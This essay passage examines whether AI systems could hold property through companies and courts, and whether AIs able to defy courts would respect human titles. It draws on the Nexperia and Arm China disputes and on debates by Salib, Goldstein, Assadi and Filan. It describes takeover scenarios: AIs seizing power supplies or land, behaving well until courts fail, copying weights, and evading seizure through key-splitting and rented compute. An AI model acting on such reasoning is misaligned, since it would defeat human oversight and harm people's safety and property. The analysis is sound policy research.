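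Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, concedes that the legal system isn't set up to hold trustees to such a duty, and wants to choose trustees who sincerely care about it. How much the courts add depends on how reliable those trustees are. If a trustee hands over the money voluntarily with probability p, and a court would force him to with probability c if he refused, the AI gets the money with probability p + (1 − p)c. With c at 80%, the court raises the chance from 95% to 99% for a very reliable trustee, and from 50% to 90% for one who would hand over the money voluntarily only half the time. The long wait is a separate problem, because if the foundation has a 3% chance of failing each year, it has a 54% chance of lasting 20 years.

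In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to become "consumers of law" even without legal personhood. In his example, a startup's agent buys market data and might sue for a refund if the seller never delivers. Kolt acknowledges the legal obstacles, though the startup could presumably sue in its own name. The easiest way for an AI to own things today may be through an ordinary company whose human directors do what the AI suggests.

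The table assumes that an AI holds its assets through a company or foundation of this kind.

| Asset | Who physically controls it | What a court order adds | Who must obey | What a rival could take without a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money in a bank | The bank, which keeps the records | Payment by the bank, or a freeze | Bank staff | Whatever a stolen login can transfer |
| Shares | The registrar keeps the list; managers run the business | A corrected register or new directors | Registrar, directors, managers | The company's plant, staff and customers |
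| Land and data centres | Guards and technicians on the site | Eviction of intruders | Bailiffs and police | The building by force, or the machines through their software |
| Rented cloud compute | The cloud company | Damages, and perhaps renewed access | The cloud company's managers | The data, by breaking in, or the capacity, by outbidding |
| Power supply | The utility and the grid operator | Reconnection | Control-room engineers | Nothing to keep, but it could cut the supply |
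| Chips on order | The manufacturer, then the carrier | Usually money instead of chips | Manufacturer, carrier, customs officers | The cargo, or the place in the queue |
| Human labour | The workers | Damages if they break a contract | The workers | The workers, through better pay or threats |
| Weights | Whoever has a copy | A ban on using the copy | Firms that the court can reach | A complete copy |
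| Cryptocurrency keys | Whoever knows the key | A freeze at an exchange | Exchanges and some token issuers | All the coins |

### Bank balances and shares

A bank balance is a debt that the bank owes its customer, so an armed rival cannot carry it off. But the bank's staff can refuse the AI's instructions, and a government can usually freeze the account under sanctions without asking a judge first. A rival with a stolen login could send the money elsewhere, though the AI's bank might recover it if it noticed quickly and the receiving bank cooperated.

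Shares are further removed from anything physical. They entitle their holder to vote for directors, who appoint managers, who instruct the people running the machines. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank ways of sharing a highly automated economy's wealth by how much control over capital each gives citizens. Cash payments from the state give citizens little control, a state investment fund gives somewhat more, and shares of their own give more still. The most control comes from a "kill switch", a device fitted to equipment that lets its owner quickly direct it, shut it down or destroy it. They admit that this may sound cartoonish and use it mainly to illustrate what tangible control would mean.

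### Data centres, electricity and rented machines

The owner of a data centre needs the same register, judge, bailiff and police as the owner of the English warehouse. But control of a data centre can be split between the guards, who control the doors, and the administrators, who control the software. If armed men take the building while the owner still has the passwords, she can lock them out of the machines, but they may then wipe the machines and install their own software unless the chips have something like a kill switch.

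A kill switch would protect a data centre by leaving raiders little worth taking, much as keeping only small stocks of ivory protected west African villages. It would not deter an enemy who only wanted to disable the machines. In March 2026, during the war in the Gulf, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Nobody disputed Amazon's title to the buildings, but the company still advised customers to move their work to other regions.

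An AI that rents computers can switch providers, but it has less control over the machines than an owner would. A landlord may need a bailiff to remove a tenant, whereas a cloud company can close an account from its own offices. An AI that rents equally from four unconnected companies loses only a quarter of its capacity if one closes its account, so using several providers may protect it better than a lawsuit. In the 2026 incidents in which AI agents entered other firms' systems, the firms involved appear to have regained control by technical means before any court acted.

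Electricity is similar, since an engineer in a control room can disconnect a site without going there. On-site generators give the owner more control, but many burn gas that arrives through someone else's pipeline. Solar panels and batteries need no fuel deliveries, but they take up a lot of land, which the owner needs either legal title or guards to keep.

### Chips on order and human labour

A buyer who has ordered chips has only a contract right, and damages are a poor substitute for the chips if the manufacturer has already promised its whole output to others. A government can also stop the delivery despite the contract. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that in October 2025 China temporarily blocked exports from a Chinese plant of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, and Honda had to halt production of some cars.

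Courts give an employer even less control over people. British courts cannot order an employee to work, so an employer can at most claim damages from one who leaves in breach of contract. Technicians turn up at a data centre because they expect wages, which an AI would normally pay from a bank account. If the bank stopped taking its instructions, the AI could offer cryptocurrency, but the technicians would have to decide whether local shops or an exchange would accept it. They might also ask for each week's pay in advance.

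### Weights and keys

A model's weights are a file, which for a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second can make a complete copy in about four and a half hours, and the owner may not notice. A court can forbid a known company to use the copy, which matters if the company has investors and customers who worry about lawsuits, but it cannot be sure of finding every copy. The AI itself normally has no title to its weights, because they belong to the company that trained it. Lacking title would make little practical difference to an AI that had a copy of its weights and somewhere to run them.

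A cryptocurrency key is a secret number. Anyone who knows it can sign a transfer, and the computers that keep the shared ledger check the signature but not who legally owns the coins. But coins left with an exchange are a debt the exchange owes the customer, like a bank balance. The main issuers of stablecoins, tokens they promise to redeem for ordinary money, can freeze the tokens in a particular account.

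Weights and keys come closest to pure possession, but both depend on hardware. Weights do nothing without chips to run them, and the staff who operate a rented server may be able to read a key stored on it, though chips that encrypt their memory make this harder. An AI that rents all its computers therefore has secure possession of its keys only while the cloud company leaves them alone, and a court order could lead the company to interfere.

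An AI could reduce the risk of a rival seizing its key by splitting the key among five machines so that any three can sign a transfer together. If each machine has an independent 10% chance of falling into the rival's hands, the chance that the rival gets at least three is about 0.9%. If one cloud company runs all five, the chance is 10% again, because the machines would all be captured together, as the links of the enforcement chain are in a coup.

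An AI would also have to spend its cryptocurrency. Most sellers of chips and electricity want bank money, and the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into bank money are subject to courts and regulators. A rival who steals the coins faces the same obstacle, although he may find it easier to wait.

### Arm China

An AI that owned a data centre through a subsidiary would also need the subsidiary's managers to follow instructions. Arm, a British chip designer, owned just under half of Arm China, a joint venture that licenses its designs to Chinese customers. In June 2020 the venture's board, with the support of Arm and the main Chinese investor, dismissed the chief executive, Allen Wu, over alleged conflicts of interest. Wu denied wrongdoing and stayed in charge.

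Wu stayed in charge by holding on to the company seal, which Russian raiders had used to take over other companies. The seal is a stamp that commits a Chinese company much as a director's signature commits an English one. The official register also still named Wu as the company's legal representative, the person entitled to act for it, and the board normally needed papers bearing the seal to change that entry. So although the investors had the votes to dismiss him, staff and customers kept dealing with him.

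The dispute lasted until April 2022, about 22 months after the dismissal, when the authorities in Shenzhen accepted new documents from the board and registered a new legal representative. Wu objected, but he lost control of the business. His control had depended on officials, because the seal protected him only while the registration office required it.

### Nexperia

At Nexperia, the people who ignored their head office had a plant as well as seals, and a court on their side.

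Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, about $4.5 billion. In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on a trade blacklist. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister invoked an emergency law to make sure that Nexperia's chips would be available in an emergency. The Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) attributes the decision to serious governance shortcomings at the company. A week later the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears company disputes, suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, and placed the votes on all but one of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator.

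These measures took effect in the Netherlands at once. In China, according to Caixin Global's *Nexperia’s China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Head Office* (2025), Nexperia's unit told its staff on 18 October to take orders only from local managers. Nexperia accuses the Chinese entities, in its *Update on company developments* (2025), of taking company seals, refusing to pay for wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut), and telling customers to pay into unauthorised bank accounts. The Chinese unit complained that the head office had interrupted wafer shipments. According to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, the plant in Dongguan had handled about 70% of Nexperia's shipments before the dispute, so the local managers held a large part of the business.

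The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025, but the Enterprise Chamber kept its measures in place and in February 2026 ordered an investigation into Nexperia. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the shares still belong to Yuching Holding, the Hong Kong company through which Wingtech owns them, and Yuching has only lost its majority of votes while the case lasts. The court left Yuching in control of one share so that it could attend shareholders' meetings and see the information shareholders receive.

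Caixin Global's *Nexperia Disables China Staff Accounts as Control Dispute Escalates* (2026) reports that Nexperia's head office disabled the accounts of every employee in China in March 2026, which disrupted some production there. The head office did not need a judge to do this. The effect seems to have been short-lived. The Chinese unit soon reported that most operations had resumed, according to The Standard's *Nexperia's China unit says most operations have resumed*, and the head office rejected the unit's claim that losing IT access had stopped it from communicating or producing. Control of the accounts let the owner interrupt the work, but staff on site could find another way to do it.

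Both companies' accounts record lost control as a loss of money, much as Barzel would have. Nexperia removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its books from 1 October 2025, although it still owned them. This contributed to one-off losses of $1.18 billion for the year, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Nexperia has also struggled to get financial data from them. Wingtech still owned Nexperia but wrote down Nexperia's value by 8.95 billion yuan, about $1.3 billion, according to The Standard's *Nexperia says it is not trying to harm Wingtech shareholders*. Wingtech's auditor could not verify 57% of Wingtech's assets, most of them inside Nexperia companies that Wingtech could not enter.

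The dispute then produced rival court orders. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan and the return of control. In August the court there froze Nexperia's shares in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026) reports. Nexperia (2026) replied that it had no control over those companies. The freeze still prevents Nexperia from selling or restructuring its holdings in them without the Chinese court's agreement. In early November Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and two of the Chinese entities in Amsterdam for $2 billion.

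On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw claims from the Dongguan case and not to enforce a new preservation order from the court there. Wingtech faces penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeys, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. Wingtech said the order has no legal effect in China, as Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports, but that it would appeal in the Netherlands. It has good reason to do both, because the Dutch court cannot enforce its order in Dongguan but Wingtech's most valuable foreign asset is a company in Nijmegen.

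The managers appointed by the Dutch court have proposed a settlement that would match legal title to actual control. Wingtech would keep the Chinese operations, and outside investors would take a majority of the rest, leaving Wingtech a minority stake. Wingtech rejected this as an expropriation, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*. The Chinese unit has found local wafer suppliers and the Dutch side has hired outside manufacturers, so the two halves need each other less than they did in October 2025.

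## Whether AIs able to ignore courts would still respect human titles

Wingtech could ignore the Dutch court's orders in Dongguan, but it still risked losing its company in Nijmegen. A court could take nothing from an AI system that could defeat any police force. Such a system would leave human owners alone only if it gained more by doing so than by taking their property. Several writers argue that it would leave them alone, though they disagree about why.

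### A game of trade and attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving misaligned AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They argue that under current law, an AI company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it at will, so an AI with its own goals has a reason to resist. Humans who expect resistance then have a reason to strike early. The payoffs below come from their paper, with the AI's listed last.

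| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. If they don't, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. The humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

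A contract not to attack would not help, because if the AI broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the claim. Salib and Goldstein instead propose small contracts that an ordinary court could enforce, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for compute. In their model, each honest trade is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends all trade permanently. After 1,667 rounds, an honest trader has 5,001, more than a side gets by attacking when the other does not.

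Peace is still not guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant AIs the rights early, while AIs are weak enough to exploit. Giving up the profit from exploiting them would be some evidence that humans intend to keep trading.

### If the courts might fail

Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and assume that trade has no fixed end. They don't calculate how a risk of court failure would change the result, but we can do so using their payoffs. Suppose the courts have a probability p of failing after each round, and the AI gets nothing more once they fail. Honest trade is then worth 3/p on average, which exceeds 5,000 only if p is below 0.06%.

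How low the risk of court failure must be for the AI to prefer trade depends on how long a round of the game lasts. If a round is a day, the AI prefers trade as long as the courts have less than about a 20% chance of failing within the year. If a round is a month, the limit is about 0.7% a year. The payoffs are invented, so these percentages are only illustrations. In general, the AI trades if its yearly profit from trade, as a share of what it could seize, is greater than the yearly hazard rate of court failure.

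An attack can also fail. If the AI would win only one time in ten and get nothing otherwise, attacking is worth 500, and the AI keeps trading as long as the chance of the courts failing is at most 0.6% a round. As the AI becomes more likely to win, this limit falls towards 0.06%. Courts would therefore have to become more reliable as AIs grew stronger, but one would expect the opposite.

Whether the AI keeps trading also depends on what it expects to happen on the day the courts fail. If it expects both sides to attack then, it will still collect 1,000, and the limit rises slightly, to 0.075%. If it expects to win alone, it will collect the full 5,000 that day, so trading until then is always better for it. Such an AI would pay its bills and respect every title until nobody could enforce them, so an owner could learn as little from its good record as from the record of the hundred policemen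 before the car accident.

An AI that can ignore judgments might also cheat on a single deal. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 instead of 3, but if the seller then refuses to deal with him, he gets 1 in each later round. Even without a court, he does better to pay unless the dealings have more than a 50% chance of ending each round. Courts therefore add little between regular partners. But Salib and Goldstein expect an economy full of AIs to involve a great many deals between strangers, where a cheat can find another victim, and they think informal norms would not be enough there.

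### Whether people remain useful

The game assumes that humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein concede that if humans don't, the rights they propose "will generate no human safety". Trade in land and minerals helps only until humans have sold them, so in the long run the plan depends on human labour being worth hiring.

One argument is that comparative advantage could give AIs a reason to hire people even for work the AIs do better. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300. An AI that wants only to discover prime numbers might likewise hire people to maintain its servers so that it can spend its computing time on primes.

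An AI will keep gaining from hiring people only if it is short of something they don't use. Suppose a technician's food and housing take 24 kilowatt-hours a day, enough to run a one-kilowatt chip for a day. If the AI is short of electricity, it gains by hiring him only if his day's work would take the chip more than 24 hours. Sooner or later, faster chips will do it in less. If the AI is short of chips but has electricity to spare, it gains from any chip time he saves. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. They hope that a very capable AI would remove the shortage, perhaps by inventing fusion reactors. It might, but it could also want the extra power for itself.

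Comparative advantage protects people who work much more than people who live on rents and dividends. An AI could hire a technician and still take his house, just as a landlord who takes over a village's fields can go on employing the villagers.

The cost of fighting gives owners more protection. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war between humans and an AI would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from war, so both prefer any settlement that gives them more than that. But the most humans can get from a settlement falls as the AI gets stronger. If the AI would win 95 times in 100, it can expect 76% from a war, so humans can get at most 24%. If it could also win without destroying anything, they can get at most 5%.

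Salib and Goldstein suggest deterring an AI from war with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if humans were about to lose. Humans could manage without those chips more easily than the AI could. That might prevent a war, but people could still give up most of what they now own in the settlement that replaced it.

### Thompson's zinc

Thompson is more hopeful, even about an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. In his example, the AI wants zinc that humans own, and can either buy it or steal it.

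He starts with a government that can still punish theft. Suppose the AI gets 10 by stealing some zinc without punishment, 6 by buying it, and −4 by stealing it and being punished. Humans lose 5 from the theft if they do nothing. If they would lose only 3 by punishing the AI, they will punish it, and the AI expects this and buys the zinc. If they would lose 8, they put up with the theft. The threat therefore deters large thefts better than small ones, and an AI that understood this could take a little zinc at a time.

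Thompson then considers cases in which humans have less and less power. If an AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, it takes less so that people don't move to one of them. A patient AI without rivals still gains from what humans produce each year, so it takes only a share, like Olson's strongman who expects to stay. If the AI has no long-term stake in people, they can refuse to produce more than they need to live on unless it pays in advance, as Leeson's caravans did. People are worse off in each successive case, but Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

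Leaving protects people better than it protects their property. A family from Mariupol can move to Kyiv, but it cannot take the flat along.

Once punishment fails, Thompson's protections all depend on humans producing something that the AI cannot get more cheaply without them. If they don't, patience can make an AI more dangerous. Suppose an AI collects 40 a year from the people on a piece of land, and could get 60 a year by covering the land with its own machines. Clearing the land would cost 200. The extra 20 a year justifies this if the AI discounts the future at less than 10% a year, so a patient AI would remove people whom a short-sighted one would leave in place.

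### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. In *The case for AI property rights*, he argues that AIs would still respect human property even if they did all the useful work and humans lived off what they owned. He reasons that each AI would fear it might be next if seizure became normal. Even an AI that kept its own property would find less to buy, because others would stop working and investing.

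Assadi's main illustration is Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, he puts at about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily win a war against them. He thinks they refrain mostly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards. The arithmetic supports this, since the seized wealth would come to only about $3,000 each for some 340 million people. Someone with $300,000 would be worse off if the seizure added even one percentage point to the chance of losing everything.

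Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth, and the AIs would divide it in proportion to what each already has. By the same reasoning, an AI gains on average from the seizure unless it adds more than h to the AI's own chance of losing everything. An added risk just above 1% would therefore protect humans who own 1% of all wealth, but humans who own 90% would need the added risk to exceed 90%. Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually, so on his argument humans would be safest once they were relatively poor. The dangerous period would come earlier, when AIs had just become able to take nearly everything, although they might still need human workers then.

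In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi and the host, Daniel Filan, debate whether AIs that could ignore courts would still respect human property. Filan points out that Alaskans own guns and would put up some fight if others tried to take their property, and that he is much like an Alaskan himself. An AI that does all the valuable work has less reason to identify with a human who does none.

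### War communism

Assadi's historical evidence comes from Russia. Between 1918 and 1921, under war communism, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned farm produce and suppressed private trade. Trotsky recalled Lenin predicting that Russia would be the greatest state in the world within half a year. Assadi told AXRP that industrial output instead fell by 80%, urban wages by about two thirds and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. His figures do not separate the effects of the policy from those of the world war and the civil war.

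Expropriation surely did much of the damage, but much of what was taken came from people who were producing things. A peasant who expects soldiers to take his grain has a reason to sow less, while a landlord who lives on rent can lose his estate without any less grain being sown.

Lenin gave up the policy in 1921 and let peasants sell their surplus again, but the landlords did not get their estates back. Cambodia also restored private land ownership but refused every claim from before 1979. So a government can restore property for the people whose work it needs and leave out the owners it dispossessed. Assadi's case is stronger over a longer period, though, because within about a decade Stalin's government was seizing the land and animals of peasants who had done well under the restored market.

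### Where weaker AIs would stand

Assadi argued on AXRP that AIs would have reason to oppose a rule that useless owners may be robbed, because AIs that are useful now will later become obsolete. He was answering Filan's suggestion that useful owners would have nothing to fear if AIs could clearly distinguish them from useless ones. Assadi imagined weak, medium and strong AIs working alongside each other. The weak ones will one day have no work but will still have savings, so they would not want such a rule. The strong ones might not fear for themselves, but they would have to worry that the others would stop working for them or demand higher wages.

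Filan then supposed that the strongest AIs do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do 40% and humans do none. The strongest could also get rid of the weaker AIs and run copies of themselves on the captured machines, whereas the Americans who conquered Alaska could not fill it with copies of themselves. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could destroy their own machines first, since a computer is easier to ruin than land. For this to work, they would have to destroy nearly all their machines. If each side's machines match its share of the work and the weaker AIs wreck half of theirs, then for every 100 machines at the start, the strongest still go from 60 to 80. The strongest would lose only their gains from trading with the weaker AIs and whatever they lose in the fight.

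Assadi's argument also depends on AIs expecting to become obsolete. An AI that could upgrade itself with each new generation would have little reason to care what happened to those that could not. Assadi asked why humans could not be upgraded too. Filan thought AIs would be much easier to upgrade, because people can design them for it, whereas the human brain did not evolve to accept new parts.

Seizures might begin even if no AI had a good reason to start one. Filan imagined each AI having a 0.5% chance of starting one anyway. With 100 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one does is about 39%, and the first seizure weakens everyone else's reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning but hoped that AIs would police one another, because each would have an interest in the system.

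How humans treat animals is the closest thing to a test of the fear of being next. Many people who work on AI risk expect AIs to become far more capable than they are, so they have a reason to promote the rule that the strong spare the weak. Filan's impression is that they are more likely to be vegetarian than the general population, but that most are not. Assadi replied that animals don't follow any such rule, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might treat humans. Both points are fair, but the people Filan had in mind have thought a great deal about how AIs might treat humans.

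### A property system without humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, make a different objection in the book's online supplement. AIs may well want property, they say, but can keep a property system that excludes humans. Robbing humans would then not make any AI fear for its own property, provided that the AIs could agree on whom the system protects and trust that this would not change.

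One of the two boundaries Assadi considers is between AIs and humans. He thinks most possible divisions of the world never lead to war, and sees no reason why this one should, since many kinds of AI would be working in mixed organisations with people. He adds that giving AIs no rights would make the division more obvious, and points to slave revolts that ended in massacres of free people.

The other boundary would admit only those who can coordinate at a superhuman level. Assadi doubts that AIs will coordinate well enough to do without ordinary property. Rational parties fail to agree mainly because each hides what it knows about its own strength and neither can bind its future self. Neural networks are hard to read, even for themselves, so AIs may not be able to solve these problems by showing each other their code, though some people expect them to. Two AIs could jointly build a third to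 enforce their treaty, but one of them might hide a back door in it.

Filan suggested on AXRP that the decisive ability might be simulating a possible partner in enough detail to see whether they would cheat. AIs could do this to one another much more easily than to people. Assadi thought humans might be able to take part through digital copies of their brains. He also thought that if AIs gained several such abilities one after another, each generation would fear being excluded by the next.

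Assadi gives the example of Amazon and a man who sells ice cream on the beach. The seller may never understand Amazon's corporate structure or software, yet Amazon does not take his stock. But Amazon answers to the same courts and police as the seller. The example shows that a gap in skill is no threat where the law is enforced, which is not in doubt.

Occupied Ukraine is a better test. The Russian property system there shuts out most owners who hold only Ukrainian documents, and this has not deterred Russians from buying flats in Mariupol. Yet in August 2026 Moscow extended its takeovers of foreign companies to Russian-owned ones. A Russian buyer can be confident that he will never be a Ukrainian refugee, but officials might still find some other fault in his claim. AIs that ignored human titles would have to promise each other that their own property was safe, and that promise would have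 to be more reliable than the one the Kremlin has made to its own businessmen. The real disagreement between Assadi and the advocates of the exclusion argument is whether AIs could do this.

### The Cherokee and the Tasmanians

Writers who expect AIs to take human property often cite colonial conquest. Assadi replies that conquerors rarely took everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948, after British rule had ended.

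Assadi argues that removing the Cherokee was a serious mistake because other tribes then had little reason to trust American offers, which made later wars worse. Thomas Jefferson, American president from 1801 to 1809, wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming so that they would need less land and could give up the rest. The Cherokee did so, but white settlers invaded their land anyway. Andrew Jackson, president from 1829, broke the treaties and removed them to what is now Oklahoma.

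This gives an owner only a little comfort. Assadi told AXRP that if the tribes had taken up farming, they might have needed only about 10% of their land, and that he imagined they would have been partly coerced into selling the rest. Filan objected that Jefferson's plan was still a large expropriation. White Americans also don't seem to have doubted their own titles after the removal, though we would expect them to if they feared being next.

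Assadi accepts that taking everything was probably rational for the takers in one case, the colonization of Tasmania. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many technologies. Some anthropologists believe they could no longer make fire, though others dispute this. Europeans arrived around 1800 and killed many Tasmanians in a brief war, and the colonial government removed most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many died. Assadi describes the Tasmanians as practically extinct, but many people in Tasmania today identify as Aboriginal, and some trace their descent to women who lived with seal hunters.

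He gives two reasons why humans would be in a better position than the Tasmanians were. The gap in ability between the Tasmanians and the Europeans was enormous from their first meeting, and the two peoples had never shared a system of property. His claim that the Europeans could not negotiate because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with is doubtful. In 1846, survivors on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country under an agreement with the governor and had kept their side of it, but they had no court to enforce the agreement.

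Avoiding a repeat of the Tasmanian case depends heavily on the speed of AI progress. AIs that improve gradually would spend years earning, saving and lending under human law before they could do without it. Assadi puts the chance of a sudden jump, in which AI software rapidly improves itself, at 5–10%. He told AXRP that the risk of a disaster such as human extinction is around 5–10% even if AIs receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Most of the remaining risk comes from a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy and no longer needs it. He accepts that property rights would do nothing to stop that.

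### Owning galaxies

People who expect AI to bring enormous growth have debated whether today's shareholders could end up owning galaxies. The idea is that a small stake in a company that sends machines to settle space would eventually become a stake in whatever the machines reach. Sceptics doubt that the machines would honour a share register on Earth.

Distance makes every weakness in the title worse. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away. A court order would take 2.5 million years to arrive, and the owner would wait another 2.5 million to learn whether anyone had obeyed it. Even if the chance of losing the title were only one in a million each year, the title would have about an 8% chance of surviving until the order arrived. The machines in Andromeda would also have little practical reason to respect the owner's claim, since they could neither hire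 him nor expect him to retaliate. They would send him a share of what they produced only if they had been built to want to, or if each feared what the others would do to a machine that stopped.

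## When legal services stop giving control in a contest between AIs

A court order sent to Andromeda is an extreme case of an order that arrives too late. On Earth, a judge can send an order to a bank in minutes, but a rival may need only hours to take what the order protects.

Suppose two AI factions, groups of AI systems that act together, both want the same data centre. One owns it through a company. The other breaks into the software, locks the owner out and starts its own work on the machines. The owner can use its title to get the site back only if a court order arrives before the rival has moved or used what it wants, and if people, or AIs that obey courts, carry out the order. The site must still depend on something that an order can cut off, such as human staff, grid power or a bank account. The police must also be outside any faction's control. Finally, both factions must expect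 these conditions to last, because a rival that expects the courts to close has little reason to behave well in the meantime.

### Orders and thefts by the clock

Courts can act quickly in an emergency. An English High Court judge is on call at nights and weekends and can freeze assets without hearing the other side first. Trials are much slower, and according to the Ministry of Justice, larger claims in the county courts of England and Wales have recently taken about a year and a half to reach one.

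| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Copying a trillion-parameter model over a fast connection | about 4.5 hours |
| Depositors starting to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023 | 1 day |
| AerCap getting an order to hold an Aeroflot plane in Sri Lanka | the day it landed |
| Dutch court's emergency measures at Nexperia, after the minister's order | 1 week |
| Notice before an eviction in England, after the judgment | at least 14 days |
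| Larger county court claim reaching trial | about 18 months |
| Arm China's board replacing the legal representative it had dismissed | 22 months |
| London judgment on the aircraft left in Russia, counted from the loss | over 3 years |

The owner has to notice a theft before she can ask a judge for help. If someone steals an AI model's weights and she notices six hours later, the thief has already copied them, and even a judge who responds immediately is too late to prevent it. She sometimes has longer to stop a theft of money, because a bank can hold a suspicious payment. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Eleven days later, its chief executive said most of it was still traceable, but other firms had frozen only about 3%.

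A data centre cannot move, so its owner can still recover it through a slow court order, but the rival will have used the machines in the meantime. If the trial takes eighteen months and chips lose 30% of their value each year, the owner gets back equipment worth 59% of what it was worth when she lost it. Normally she would claim damages for the rest, but in an AI contest the rival may have won by then, and nobody could make it pay. An emergency order is therefore worth much more to a faction than the right to a trial.

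### Officers that obey courts

The officer who carries out a court's order is now a person. If AI systems take over that work, they have to obey the court too. Kolt considers whether the threat of punishment could make AIs follow the law. A court might confiscate a lawbreaking AI's assets or order someone to retrain or delete it. He points out that punishment may be impossible when the AI is more capable than the people trying to punish it, and that nobody knows whether the threat would deter it.

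Kolt finds it more promising, in theory, to build AIs that treat the law as binding even when nobody will punish them for breaking it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that people in a well-functioning legal system have this attitude. Kolt says this would be hard to achieve in AI, partly because AI systems tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a test without achieving its purpose.

An AI bailiff genuinely committed to the law might do better than a human one in a crisis. It has no family to protect and need not leave its post because its colleagues have, so the cascade of departures that emptied the force of a hundred officers might never start. But Kolt also expects developers to build most legal AI on a handful of underlying models, so a flaw or hidden instruction in one of them could affect the register, the judge's drafting assistant and the bailiff on the same day.

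### What the asset still needs

A court gets much of its power over an asset from the people who keep the asset working. Many data centres store only a day or two of diesel for their generators, so an order to the electricity company can stop an intruder within the week, even if bailiffs can't get into the building. The order does nothing if the site can run on its own solar panels and batteries. Freezing a faction's bank accounts also does nothing once its suppliers accept cryptocurrency.

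A faction without robots can still hire people to do physical work. Kolt mentions websites where AI agents can already do this. A hired person can also sign papers or file a claim for an AI without legal standing, but the AI then depends on people whom a court can summon.

These dependencies expose the lawful owner as well, because a rival that takes over the grid's control room can cut off her power.

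### Who controls the enforcers

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how a faction might come to control the enforcers without attacking them. Governments competing with one another give AI companies their own, looser laws. The companies absorb much of the economy, including energy and logistics, and become part of the security state because their systems are so important to defence. They can then cut off a country or a disfavoured firm from essential software, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. He considers this scenario unlikely but catastrophic. A court in such a country might still rule against one of these companies, but the officers ordered to enforce the ruling would be using the company's software to do their jobs.

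AIs might also set up their own enforcers. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein imagines AI systems pooling money through digital currencies and paying for police to protect them from hostile humans and other AIs. Such a force might grow until it could resist a small state. An owner might then need both the court and the AI police to accept her title. Fitzpatrick found that where two systems of authority compete over land, neither may be able to keep outsiders off the land.

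### Why a growing rival is hard to bind

Goldstein's main worry about bargains between AIs and humans is that the balance of power would keep changing. Suppose that a war would destroy 20% of everything, and that an AI faction would have a 30% chance of winning it this year but a 70% chance next year. If humans fight now, they can expect to get 56% of what exists today. Next year the AI can expect 56% from fighting, so it will reject any settlement that leaves humans more than 44%. Humans who foresee this may do better to fight now, although both sides would prefer a lasting peace on today's terms.

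A court could remove this reason to fight by holding the AI next year to a division agreed today, but only if the AI had not grown too strong for the court to control. Goldstein's remedies include capping increases in AI capabilities, which would keep the balance of power steadier. He also thinks AIs and humans lack obvious stopping points in a conflict, since an AI faction may have no cities or borders that both sides could agree to spare.

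### If courts have six months left

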